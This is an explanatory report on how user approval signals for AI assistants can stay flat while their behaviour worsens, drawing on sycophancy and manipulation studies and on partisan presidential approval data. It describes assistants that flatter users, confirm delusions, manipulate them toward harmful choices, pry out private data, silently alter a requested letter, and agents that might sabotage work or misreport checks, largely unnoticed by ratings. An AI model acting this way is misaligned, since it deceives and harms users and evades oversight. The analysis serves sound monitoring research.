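# Why user approval of an AI assistant may stay flat as its behavior worsens

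## What do user approval signals record, and how could they miss misbehavior?

Companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect approval signals, which are evidence of how well users like an assistant. These signals include thumbs-up clicks, choices between two replies, return visits, reviews, and survey answers. Companies use them to train their assistants and to look for problems after release, on the reasonable assumption that people dislike an assistant that lies to them or harms them.

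Users who have grown devoted to an assistant may keep approving of it when it misbehaves, much as some voters keep approving of a politician through scandals that would lose him anyone else's support. Misbehavior here means deceiving or harming users or other people, or breaking the maker's stated rules. Examples include inventing a legal precedent and encouraging a delusion. If devoted users do respond this way, a company could see steady approval figures while its product got worse. How likely that is depends first on what the figures measure.

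### What each signal records

The most familiar signal is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply, which few people press. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant for nine weeks, and found thumbs ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of Asta, an AI tool for scientific research, rated under 2% of its reports this way.

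A click looks like a verdict on one reply, but it often takes in more. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trains the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found that users often skip the early replies in which a character asks what they mean, and press thumbs-up at the end, amid the thanks and goodbyes. On Claude, Anthropic's assistant, a rating applies to the whole conversation, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

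The users who give feedback are also an unrepresentative sample. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose quality was estimated at 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction, and argues that users give feedback far more often when something breaks than when they are delighted. Yet *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) found mostly favorable ratings in about 5,000 rated conversations with assistants for manual tasks, with ratings clustered at 1 and 5 on a five-point scale. The average thumbs rating therefore means little by itself. A change in the average means more, provided the same kinds of people keep giving feedback, but Sharma and colleagues warn that they may not. As models improve, complaints about basic failures could become rare, which would change the mix of people giving feedback.

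A preference pair consists of two replies to the same prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred, so it covers only a single reply, judged against one alternative. Meta gets these pairs mainly from trained annotators. Users also supply them. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that ChatGPT showed people head-to-head comparisons "millions of times a day". LM Arena, a public leaderboard described in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, scores models by the same kind of choice.

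In an A/B test, the company compares whole versions of a model by giving them to randomly chosen groups of users. Meta typically assigns 10% of traffic to each group and reads the result after a week. It tracks "breadth", roughly how regularly a user engages at all, and "depth", the amount of engagement among those who engaged. The company infers from use whether people like a version, so users don't have to express an opinion. A harm that takes a month to appear will not affect a result read after a week.

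Retention, the share of users who come back, reflects users' judgment of the product. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported that the rate of return had become an important measure inside OpenAI by April 2025. Software can log retention for every user, so the data isn't sparse like thumbs ratings, but it arrives late and doesn't show why users return or leave. Retention does vary slightly with quality. Asta's users returned after 62.3% of the reports that an AI judge rated highly and after 54.7% of those it rated poorly.

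Public reviews judge a product or the company behind it, and they come only from people who choose to write one. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) gathered 13.8 million reviews of companies of all kinds from the site Trustpilot. The mean was 4.18 stars out of five, and only 13% of reviews gave two, three or four stars. Ratings may depend as much on how a site collects and displays reviews as on what customers think. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) examined months in which opinion of a video game turned. In one band of games, the displayed rating fell in 42% of such months before the platform started prompting players for reviews, and in 12% afterwards. The evidence that the prompt caused this change is weak, because a comparison with a neighboring band gives a range of possible effects that includes zero.

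What a survey measures depends on what it asks. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), participants separately rated their satisfaction with the output, their satisfaction with the conversation and their own productivity. Researchers can also pay people to rate every reply, so the data doesn't come only from users who choose to give feedback. The 115 participants in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) labeled 8,060 replies and were satisfied with 84% of them. They also marked separately whether each reply contained made-up content. Companies rarely have data this complete on their ordinary users.

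### How companies use the signals

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them, and an update makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. People cannot score every reply in a long training run, so developers train a second model on people's ratings to predict which replies people will prefer. This second model, called a reward model, then scores replies in their place.

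The standard formula for preference pairs, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each reply a score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Suppose reply A praises a user's business plan and has a score of 2, while reply B points out a flaw in it and has a score of 1. The difference of 1 gives a predicted chance of about 73% that a rater picks A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the predicted probability of the choices raters made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the recorded choice. In this example it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if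 the rater picked B, so an unlikely choice moves the scores more.

The formula uses only the difference between the two replies' scores, so adding ten points to both leaves the prediction unchanged. A pairwise comparison therefore cannot record that both replies were unacceptable. A user's fondness for the assistant also cancels out if it raises both scores equally. It affects the prediction only if it favors one reply, perhaps the one that sounds more like the persona, the stable character that users perceive in a model or have built with it. A thumbs rating applies to a single reply, so the effect of fondness does not cancel out.

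Meta's latest reported reward model agreed with annotators on only about 75% of pairs from existing conversations and 65% of pairs from live chats. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict thumbs feedback and whether a user would continue within ten minutes, but they did not use these predictions directly as rewards. They concluded that a model trained to earn thumbs-ups could learn to favor long answers over clarifying questions and to imitate the flattery at the end of a chat. OpenAI did add thumbs data to the reward for an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but it withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. OpenAI trains its models for correctness, safety and compliance with its published rules as well as for user liking.

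Companies monitor the same signals in aggregate and treat a fall as a reason to investigate. They run A/B tests before a full launch and track complaints afterwards. They also follow daily active users on dashboards, as Schechner and colleagues reported of OpenAI.

Users catch problems that automated checks miss. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback within conversations came from an unsatisfying answer. Training on that feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that models fixed specific faults more often when they had the user's feedback, and that AI judges often failed to recognize the better answer. The absence of complaints is harder to interpret.

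### Loyalty, satisfaction and habit

Loyalty is a lasting wish to keep and defend a particular model, persona or brand, regardless of how it has behaved lately. Satisfaction depends on recent behavior, so a satisfied user soon becomes dissatisfied if the assistant starts inventing facts. Habit requires no opinion of the assistant. Someone may open the same one every morning because it came with their phone, and switch without regret when their next phone comes with another.

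Loyalty is easiest to see when users refuse an available alternative. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users objected that the newer model was no substitute. Fortune (2026) quoted one who wrote that other models say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

Identity attachment is a stronger form of loyalty, in which a user feels criticism of the model as criticism of herself or her group. She takes offense at a damning news story about her assistant that a merely loyal user could shrug off. Emotional dependence is different, though it may well accompany identity attachment. In the Claude conversations where Sharma and colleagues found signs of emotional attachment, the attachment was overwhelmingly to the AI itself, and much less often to a character the user had constructed.

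The usual approval signals cannot distinguish satisfaction from habit or loyalty. A daily visit leaves the same log entry in all three cases.

### Four ways for approval to stay flat

If user approval works as a warning, average approval should fall as misbehavior becomes more severe. The claim under test is that among loyal users it stays flat over much of the range from a trivial slip to serious harm, or dips and then settles at a floor, a level below which it seems not to fall however severe the misbehavior. The overall level of approval doesn't matter for this test. A 55% rating that holds through every scandal is useless as a warning, even though a fall from 90% to 60% after a scandal would be a useful one. Testing the claim requires a measure of severity that does not come from the ratings themselves.

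The simplest explanation for flat approval is that users do not notice the misbehavior. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated Claude interactions, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave thumbs-ups at an above-average rate in conversations where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs through the assistant. The rate was well below average where users had acted against their own values on its advice, often with signs of regret. This suggests that ratings can fall once people recognize a harm. Some harms, however, fall on people who cannot rate the assistant, such as a user's sister whom it slanders.

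Users may also notice the misbehavior and excuse it. A lawyer whose assistant invents a precedent might decide that he worded his question badly, or that the company made a good model worse with clumsy restrictions. Since he doesn't blame the assistant, he has no reason to lower his rating of it.

A different user condemns the conduct outright but still approves overall, because she cares more about the assistant's company or familiar voice, or believes the rivals are worse. A single overall rating cannot distinguish her from the lawyer, but a survey could if it asked separately whether the assistant did wrong and whether the user wants to keep it.

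People with no loyalty to an assistant also forgive honest mistakes and tolerate faults in a useful tool. But if their tolerance is fixed, approval starts to fall once the misbehavior exceeds it. For excuses or offsetting considerations to keep approval flat as misbehavior gets much worse, they must either grow with the misbehavior or depend on something it doesn't affect. Loyalty could supply either kind. Approval can also stay flat without loyalty if users don't notice the misbehavior.

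Finally, the users who object may have left. Suppose 60 devoted users rate an assistant 4.5 out of 5 and 40 others rate it 4.0, for an average of 4.3. When the assistant begins to deceive people, the 40 lower their rating to 2.0. If everyone stays, the average falls to 3.5. If the 40 leave, it rises to 4.5, though nobody likes the assistant any better. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who is counted. It can happen without loyalty, but loyalty makes it worse because devoted users stay whatever happens and become a growing share of users.

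The economist Albert O. Hirschman described a similar process in Nigeria's railways. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that the customers most likely to complain had moved their freight to trucks, so the railways lost the people who might have pressed them to improve. Hirschman also saw a benefit in loyalty, since a customer who will not leave has more reason to speak up, so we can't simply assume that loyal users stay quiet.

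In the Google data, developers who stopped using the coding assistant had earlier written to it in a more negative tone than those who stayed, though the correlation was weak, at 0.15. Whether a company notices such departures depends on how its metrics treat users who leave. Meta's breadth measure counts an absent user as a zero, while its depth measure leaves that user out of the average.

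## Do users rate an assistant lower when it misbehaves, even without loyalty?

Users lower their ratings when they recognize that an assistant has harmed them, but when they don't notice the harm, ratings can hold steady or rise, even among people who started using the assistant minutes earlier and have no loyalty to it. Most of the evidence is about sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good advice. Sycophancy counts as misbehavior when it misleads people, for instance about whether they treated someone badly.

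### Thumbs ratings of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations for three kinds of what they call disempowerment. In reality distortion, the assistant gives users a false picture of the world, perhaps by agreeing that strangers are stalking them. In value judgment distortion, users let the assistant make moral judgments for them and may end up with views that aren't really their own. In action distortion, they let it make personal decisions or choose their words, as when they send a partner a breakup message that it wrote.

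The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values or what happened next, so they mainly graded the potential for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. For reality distortion, leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected is mild, endorsing a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe. A small model first removed conversations that were irrelevant, including purely technical work, or in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as regret.

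More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because the ratings analysis depends on the distinction between mild and moderate, which are only one level apart.

Severe cases were rare in ordinary use. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three kinds of distortion, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. The researchers used a separate sample of rated conversations to compare the share of thumbs-ups in flagged conversations with the share overall. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups, and the pattern was consistent across subject areas.

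The most likely reason is that these users got what they asked for. In cases of reality distortion, the assistant mostly agreed emphatically with something the user already believed, and seldom invented falsehoods. Users asked questions like "am I crazy?" and built on the reassurance. In the other two kinds of cases, they asked for a verdict or a script and often accepted it with a word like "perfect".

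Verdicts and scripts that users rate highly may be harmless. Someone who asks for a finished message and likes it may have lost nothing, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply want to defer. Reality distortion is closer to misbehavior, because confirming a user's delusion deceives him even if he asked for confirmation.

Where the harm seemed to have happened, ratings were high when users had adopted false beliefs and low when they regretted their actions. Users who had adopted false beliefs wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of those beliefs. Most showed no regret. Users who regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted wrote things like "it wasn't me". Ratings were also low where users showed signs of having made moral judgments that weren't their own.

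This split comes partly from the method. The classifier often identified harmful actions by the user's regret and harmful beliefs by the user's stated conviction, so it had already sorted conversations by something close to the user's mood before anyone compared the ratings. The data do show that a misled user may click thumbs-up, but they can't establish that recognizing a harm causes a lower rating.

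The ratings are also hard to interpret because each one covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may reflect many good replies around one harmful one. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply at the same point. Users also choose whether to rate, and someone who exchanges dozens of messages with an assistant probably liked it already. Some may have been loyal to Claude, so these data can't establish what happens without loyalty, though experiments that randomly assign people unfamiliar assistants can.

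### Experiments with flattering assistants

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models take the user's side. On average the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of cases when given 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

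The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, after preregistering their analysis plans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o.

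After the live chat, participants who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologize or make amends. In the two experiments with written disputes, flattery reduced this willingness by 28% and 21%. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

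Participants nonetheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In both the live chat and one of the written experiments, they were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for participants' familiarity with AI. Loyalty can't explain the result, because participants had little time to form it in one conversation with an assigned model.

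Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, that they told the critical model in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had also chosen conflicts in which either side might reasonably be right. The critical model may therefore have been as unfair as the flattering one it was compared with, and participants may have marked it down for condemning them. The written disputes are better evidence about misbehavior, because the forum's readers had agreed that the person was in the wrong.

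One of the written experiments also showed that users who rate a reply lower aren't necessarily less influenced by it. The researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI rated it lower on quality and trust, but its flattery swayed their judgment just as much.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison. Its five preregistered studies, with 3,075 people in total, tested a sycophantic assistant against a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one study, 391 people each discussed a personal problem with one of the two assistants. They rated the sycophantic assistant higher for understanding and for recognizing their strengths, but their ratings of its practical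 advice were not clearly different.

The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and a fourth group used no assistant. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had already done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that automatic agreement could cause harm.

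Participants consistently found the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. They felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Other session ratings stayed flat or fell slightly. By the end, participants were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the sycophantic assistant as to close friends and family.

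But users of the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating their satisfaction 5.51 out of seven, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people. The researchers' analysis suggests that human company seemed less satisfying by comparison, because the assistant now seemed almost as understanding as the people they knew. The difference is small, and the researchers had labeled this measure exploratory in advance. They found no significant effect on participants' intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them.

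A user's rating of the assistant could hardly reflect this harm, because she would have to notice that she enjoyed her friends slightly less and then trace the change to conversations she had liked. She also couldn't compare herself with how she would have been after three weeks with the neutral assistant. The study provides little evidence about whether she would eventually have left, because participants received a bonus for completing all 12 sessions.

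In a final study, 500 people talked briefly to all three assistants, without labels, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity. Nearly half the participants preferred one of the other two assistants to the sycophantic one, so a company that looked only at the most popular assistant would miss a large disagreement among its users.

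These studies compare more flattery with less. Testing whether approval stays flat requires several levels of worsening behavior, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closest to providing them. Naveed and Fain gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. One set prioritized accuracy over agreement, one left the model's default behavior unchanged, and the other two called for mild and strong sycophancy.

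In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions without that pressure.

The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version scored lowest on respect and satisfaction, averaging 3.76 out of five for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default. The researchers found no significant differences in respect, satisfaction or trust among the other three versions, although accuracy under pressure had fallen from about 60% to 9%.

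That looks like approval staying flat as behavior worsens, but accuracy and approval were measured on different tasks. People discussing a four-day week may never have received a false answer to mark down. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed modest differences. It couldn't separate the effects of agreement and tone either, so bluntness may have lowered the accuracy-first version's ratings. Tone seems a weaker explanation in the work of Cheng and colleagues, who varied warmth separately and found no clear effect on quality ratings or people's intention to return.

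### Harm that users recognize and harm they miss

To recognize a harm, a user has to notice what the assistant did and see that it was bad for her. In Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the experiments with written disputes and live chats, says users know that models flatter them but not that the flattery makes them more self-centered and morally dogmatic. A model's wording can also help hide the flattery. When a user asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model credited him with "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

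The university's article also claims, on weak evidence, that participants found the flattering and critical assistants equally objective, and so could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. Cheng and colleagues had a model search participants' written reflections for remarks about objectivity or fairness. It found them in 7% of reflections on the flattering assistant and 8% of those on the critical one, not a significant difference. More than nine in ten participants didn't raise the subject, so we don't know what they thought about it.

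A direct test would give everyone the same harmful assistant and help only some of them recognize the harm. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) did this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 people seeking advice. The assistant secretly steered each of them toward something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. About half the participants saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. The screen then labeled the manipulative replies, and users could open an explanation of each tactic and the motive behind it.

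People who saw the warnings judged the assistant less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned, and its advice more biased. Their beliefs moved 78% less toward the assistant's hidden goal. Both groups talked to the same manipulative assistant, so the warnings must have caused the difference. This is the best evidence that people approve of an assistant less when they recognize its manipulation. But the warnings also suggested how to judge the assistant, and no group saw warnings on an honest assistant, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the label alone.

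Ordinary users get no such help. When two of the researchers independently searched 100 replies for manipulative tactics, they agreed only moderately. A user absorbed in their own problem will probably miss more than the researchers did.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) shows how people judge a manipulative assistant when nobody points out the manipulation. Participants discussed financial or emotional decisions with a neutral assistant, a manipulative one, or a manipulative one given explicit psychological strategies. The table gives the share of participants who called each assistant helpful and the share who, without being asked, mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

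| Assistant | Financial: noticed a motive | Financial: found it helpful | Emotional: noticed a motive | Emotional: found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 87.1% |
| Manipulative | 13.2% | 86.8% | 8.1% | 86.4% |
| Manipulative, with strategies | 28.9% | 78.9% | 9.7% | 75.6% |

In the financial conversations, approval fell as suspicion rose. In the emotional ones, the plain manipulative assistant got almost the same approval as the neutral one, and few people suspected it. Approval of the manipulative assistant with strategies was about 11 points lower in the emotional conversations, although hardly more people voiced suspicion, so something besides recognizing the manipulation must also affect ratings. Perhaps people found its tactics unpleasant in themselves. Approval stayed above 75% even when the assistant was working against its users.

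Approval can also rise when an assistant misbehaves. *Power of Words* (2025) tested chatbots that coaxed private information out of people. In one setting, a chatbot that adapted its strategy scored higher than an ordinary chatbot on trust, satisfaction and ease of use. Participants often saw its questions as necessary and helpful for the task.

Misbehavior that users miss can raise approval or leave it unchanged, probably depending on whether it comes with something they enjoy. Flattery is pleasant, and prying questions can feel like personal attention, so both may raise ratings. A hidden flaw in a spreadsheet gives the user nothing to enjoy, so it should not change the rating until something goes wrong.

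The average rating then depends on how many users notice the flattery. Suppose flattery adds half a point to the rating of each user who misses it and takes two points from each user who recognizes it. If 10% recognize it, the average rises by a quarter of a point, so a company could see a better average while a tenth of its users were angry. The average falls only if more than 20% recognize it.

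Users who notice misbehavior don't always approve of the assistant less, either. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined posts by ChatGPT users who had noticed its flattery. Some said ChatGPT's reflexive agreement made it useless for analysis. Others liked the flattery and defended it, including a mental health professional who described the affirmation as validation and healing.

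Users may also recognize a problem too late for it to affect their rating. The Claude users who regretted their messages had returned to the same conversation to complain. If a user realized a week later that she had sent the wrong message but never went back, that conversation would not show her regret.

### Misbehavior that these studies leave untested

Nearly all of this evidence comes from conversations about personal matters or opinions. Assistants increasingly work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and the user may then see only the finished product. An agent could sabotage the work by planting a flaw in a program, or deceive the user by reporting a check it never ran. Sharma and colleagues screened out purely technical work before grading conversations, so their thumbs analysis doesn't cover such cases.

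The closest evidence is an experiment with 360 people in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026). In a fictional scenario, participants decided to withdraw from an investment and asked an assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant instead wrote a letter that suspended the investment and kept it pending. The full letter was on the screen, but nothing marked the change, and 45 of the 60 sent it.

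Some of them may have been content with a suspension. Of the 45, 34 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension, while the other 11 still said they wanted to cancel. Many participants changed their minds in the same direction as the 34 even when the assistant obeyed.

Yang asked people whether the assistant had questioned their decision, but didn't measure satisfaction. On a seven-point scale, people who got the wrong letter averaged 2.57, almost the same as the 2.52 from people whose assistant had done as they asked. When the assistant objected openly, the averages ranged from about 4 to 5. If approval depends on what people notice, an assistant that openly disagrees could be rated lower than one that silently disobeys.

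The assistant in that experiment followed a script, but Yang found that real models do something similar. He had six models help a founder work through concerns about taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board about the decision. In 36 of 90 runs, the model's email announced a pause or delay instead.

Harm to third parties is another gap. In the experiments on personal disputes, the people who went without an apology did not rate the assistant. Sharma and colleagues leave harm to other people for future work, and they screened out conversations in which the user had malicious aims. Someone who wants help harassing a former partner would presumably be pleased to get it, but the thumbs analysis can't confirm this.

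The experiments also stop well short of grave harm. Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts for the live chat to spare participants distress, and Sharma and colleagues combined moderate and severe cases when they compared ratings. None of these studies follows the same users as misbehavior grows from a small deception into a serious one they can't overlook.

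## Why does a politician's approval stop falling among supporters?

Polls on US presidents cover far longer periods than the experiments with AI assistants, though each poll uses a new sample. For more than seventy years, pollsters have asked Americans whether they approve of the way the president is handling his job and have sorted the answers by party. In several recent presidencies, approval within the president's own party seemed to stop falling once it reached a certain level, though some earlier presidents lost about a third of their party's approval.

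### Approval by party since 1953

The table gives the highest and lowest yearly averages from Pew Research Center's *Partisan gap in presidential approval is wider now than in past decades*, which combines Gallup's polls up to 1993 with Pew's own polls since then. The figures exclude people who only lean toward a party. The table leaves out Kennedy and Ford, who each served less than three years.

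| President | Own party, highest | Own party, lowest | Other party, highest | Other party, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower (R) | 93% | 82% | 57% | 37% |
| Johnson (D) | 84% | 58% | 64% | 26% |
| Nixon (R) | 85% | 53% | 49% | 13% |
| Carter (D) | 72% | 46% | 46% | 24% |
| Reagan (R) | 89% | 77% | 39% | 23% |
| George H. W. Bush (R) | 89% | 71% | 55% | 17% |
| Clinton (D) | 86% | 72% | 36% | 18% |
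| George W. Bush (R) | 92% | 63% | 46% | 8% |
| Obama (D) | 87% | 77% | 23% | 10% |
| Trump, first term (R) | 89% | 83% | 8% | 4% |
| Biden (D) | 87% | 72% | 10% | 4% |
| Trump, second term to July 2026 (R) | 87% | 81% | 6% | 5% |

Nixon's approval among Republicans dropped from 85% in the year he won reelection to 53% in the months before he resigned over Watergate. George W. Bush's fell more slowly, declining every year from 2002 until he left office. Johnson's and Carter's approval among Democrats fell by similar amounts.

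Approval among supporters has mostly stayed within a narrower range since then. It varied by about 10 points over Obama's eight years and by about 6 in Trump's first term, though it fell by 16 under Biden. But narrow ranges aren't new, since Eisenhower's was only 11 points. A steady rating also doesn't show blind loyalty if a president gives his supporters little reason to change their minds.

Approval has changed more in the other party than in the president's own. Around half of Democrats approved of Eisenhower in a typical year, whereas no more than about one in ten approved of Trump. When nearly all opponents already disapprove, any large fall in a president's overall rating has to come from independents and his own supporters. Outside the Beltway's *Trump's Job Approval* quotes an Associated Press report that between 33% and 43% of adults viewed Trump favorably for more than five years.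 It adds that Biden's job approval fluctuated about as much as Trump's, which suggests that the stability isn't unique to one politician.

### How much the economy still counts

Lebo and Cassino (2007), in *The Aggregated Consequences of Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether supporters respond to a president's performance, measured by official inflation and unemployment figures. Using Gallup's monthly approval ratings from January 1955 to April 2005, they estimated how approval among Democrats, Republicans and independents changed in the three months after a change in the economy. They made separate estimates for good and bad economic news, and for Democratic and Republican presidents.

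Each party's supporters responded to three of the four kinds of economic news when the other party held the presidency. Under their own president, they didn't respond clearly to any of the four, except that their approval rose slightly when unemployment fell. When unemployment rose by one percentage point under a Democratic president, for example, Republicans' approval of him fell by about 10 points two months later, but the same rise under a Republican president had no clear effect on their approval. Independents' approval rose under presidents of both parties when unemployment fell.

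Republicans' approval of Democratic presidents also fell, by about 11 points, when unemployment fell by one percentage point. Lebo and Cassino suggest that Republicans either thought these presidents should have been fighting inflation or twisted good news into bad. Opponents may therefore react to the economy without judging the president fairly.

Supporters did respond to political events. A minor event that reflected badly on the president lowered approval of a Republican president by about 7 points among Republicans, and of a Democratic president by about 4 points among Democrats. Lebo and Cassino argue that this is because a crisis on the front page is hard to ignore or argue away, while someone who dislikes one economic statistic can easily find a more favorable one. Over the full fifty years, supporters' approval varied almost as much as opponents', with standard deviations of 12 and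 15 points. The analysis also covered only the three months before each rating, so it could have missed the effect of a long slump such as Carter's.

*Motivated Reasoning, Public Opinion, and Presidential Approval* (Donovan, Kellstedt and colleagues, 2019) compared presidential approval with people's own assessments of the economy from Reagan to Obama. The connection weakened over time among both supporters and opponents, but earlier among opponents. This seems to contradict Lebo and Cassino, who had found opponents more responsive to the economy, but the two studies cover different periods, and people's assessments of the economy can differ from the official figures. Together, the studies suggest that supporters have long discounted economic statistics, and that opponents' approval has more recently come to depend less on the economy too.

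Partisanship also determines only part of what people think about the economy. If it determined everything, Republicans would have called the economy healthy as soon as Trump took office in 2017. WashU's *Partisanship, the economy and presidential accountability* (2021) describes a study that surveyed people repeatedly and found that their views shifted more gradually, and by less, than the researchers expected.

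### Trump's approval in 2026

Trump's second term has tested his support among Republicans harder than his first. His average approval among Republicans in Pew's polls fell from 87% in 2025 to 81% in the first half of 2026. *Trump's sinking approval leaves GOP candidates in a bind* (Pantazi and Lotz, 2026) reports that three national polls in October put it at 76%, 76% and 79%. His approval among all respondents was 33%, 34% and 36%, a record or second-term low in each poll.

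Averages of many polls were somewhat higher. In *How Trump's approval rating changed 4 weeks after midterm loss*, Stanton (2026) gives an average of 39.1% on November 5, two days after Trump's party lost heavily in the midterm elections, and 38.1% on December 1.

One of the October polls, by Fox News, separated Republicans who identify with MAGA (Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement) from those who don't. Trump's approval was 95% among MAGA Republicans and 47% among the others. Since it was 76% among all Republicans in the poll, about 60% of those Republicans must have identified with MAGA.

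The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because approval of Trump is almost guaranteed to be high among people who call themselves MAGA. People adopt the label largely because they support him, and someone who turns against him will probably drop it.

### Supporters who know the bad news

Supporters may interpret bad news in the president's favor. Eric Hildenbrand, a 76-year-old Trump voter in San Diego, told the Associated Press in 2025 that prices were still rising, but he blamed California's Democratic leaders and supposed that prices were dropping elsewhere. This is selective blame, in which a supporter accepts that something bad has happened but holds someone other than his favored politician responsible.

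His answer fits Lebo and Cassino's explanation of their results, which is motivated reasoning. This means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. Their data can't confirm this explanation, because monthly averages don't show how anyone reasoned. Experiments on individual supporters test it more directly.

Surveys can at least show whether supporters know things are going badly. In PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026), 52% of Republicans said the economy was going in the wrong direction, up from 29% a year earlier. Yet 77% agreed that Trump was a strong leader who should have the power he needs. The two figures add up to 129%, so at least 29% of Republicans must have held both views.

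These people knew about the bad economic news. Some may have made excuses for Trump, as Hildenbrand did. Others may have concluded, reasonably, that a president has limited control over the economy or that immigration mattered more to them. We can't tell from the survey which answers were excuses and which were sincere judgments about what matters.

### Supporters who do not see the bad news

Other supporters may never see the news, or may avoid it. Lebo and Cassino cite polls in which the share of Republicans following the Iraq War "very closely" fell from 59% in April 2004 to 41% two years later, as the war went badly. George W. Bush's average approval among Republicans still fell, from 87% in 2004 to 76% in 2006.

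In *Collision with Collusion*, Darr, Kalmoe and colleagues tested what happens when supporters can't avoid the news. In June 2017 they paid people to use a specially built news site as their main source of news for a week, and 1,187 completed the study. The investigation into possible collusion between Trump's campaign and Russia was dominating the headlines. The site showed these stories to a randomly chosen group and left most of them out for everyone else.

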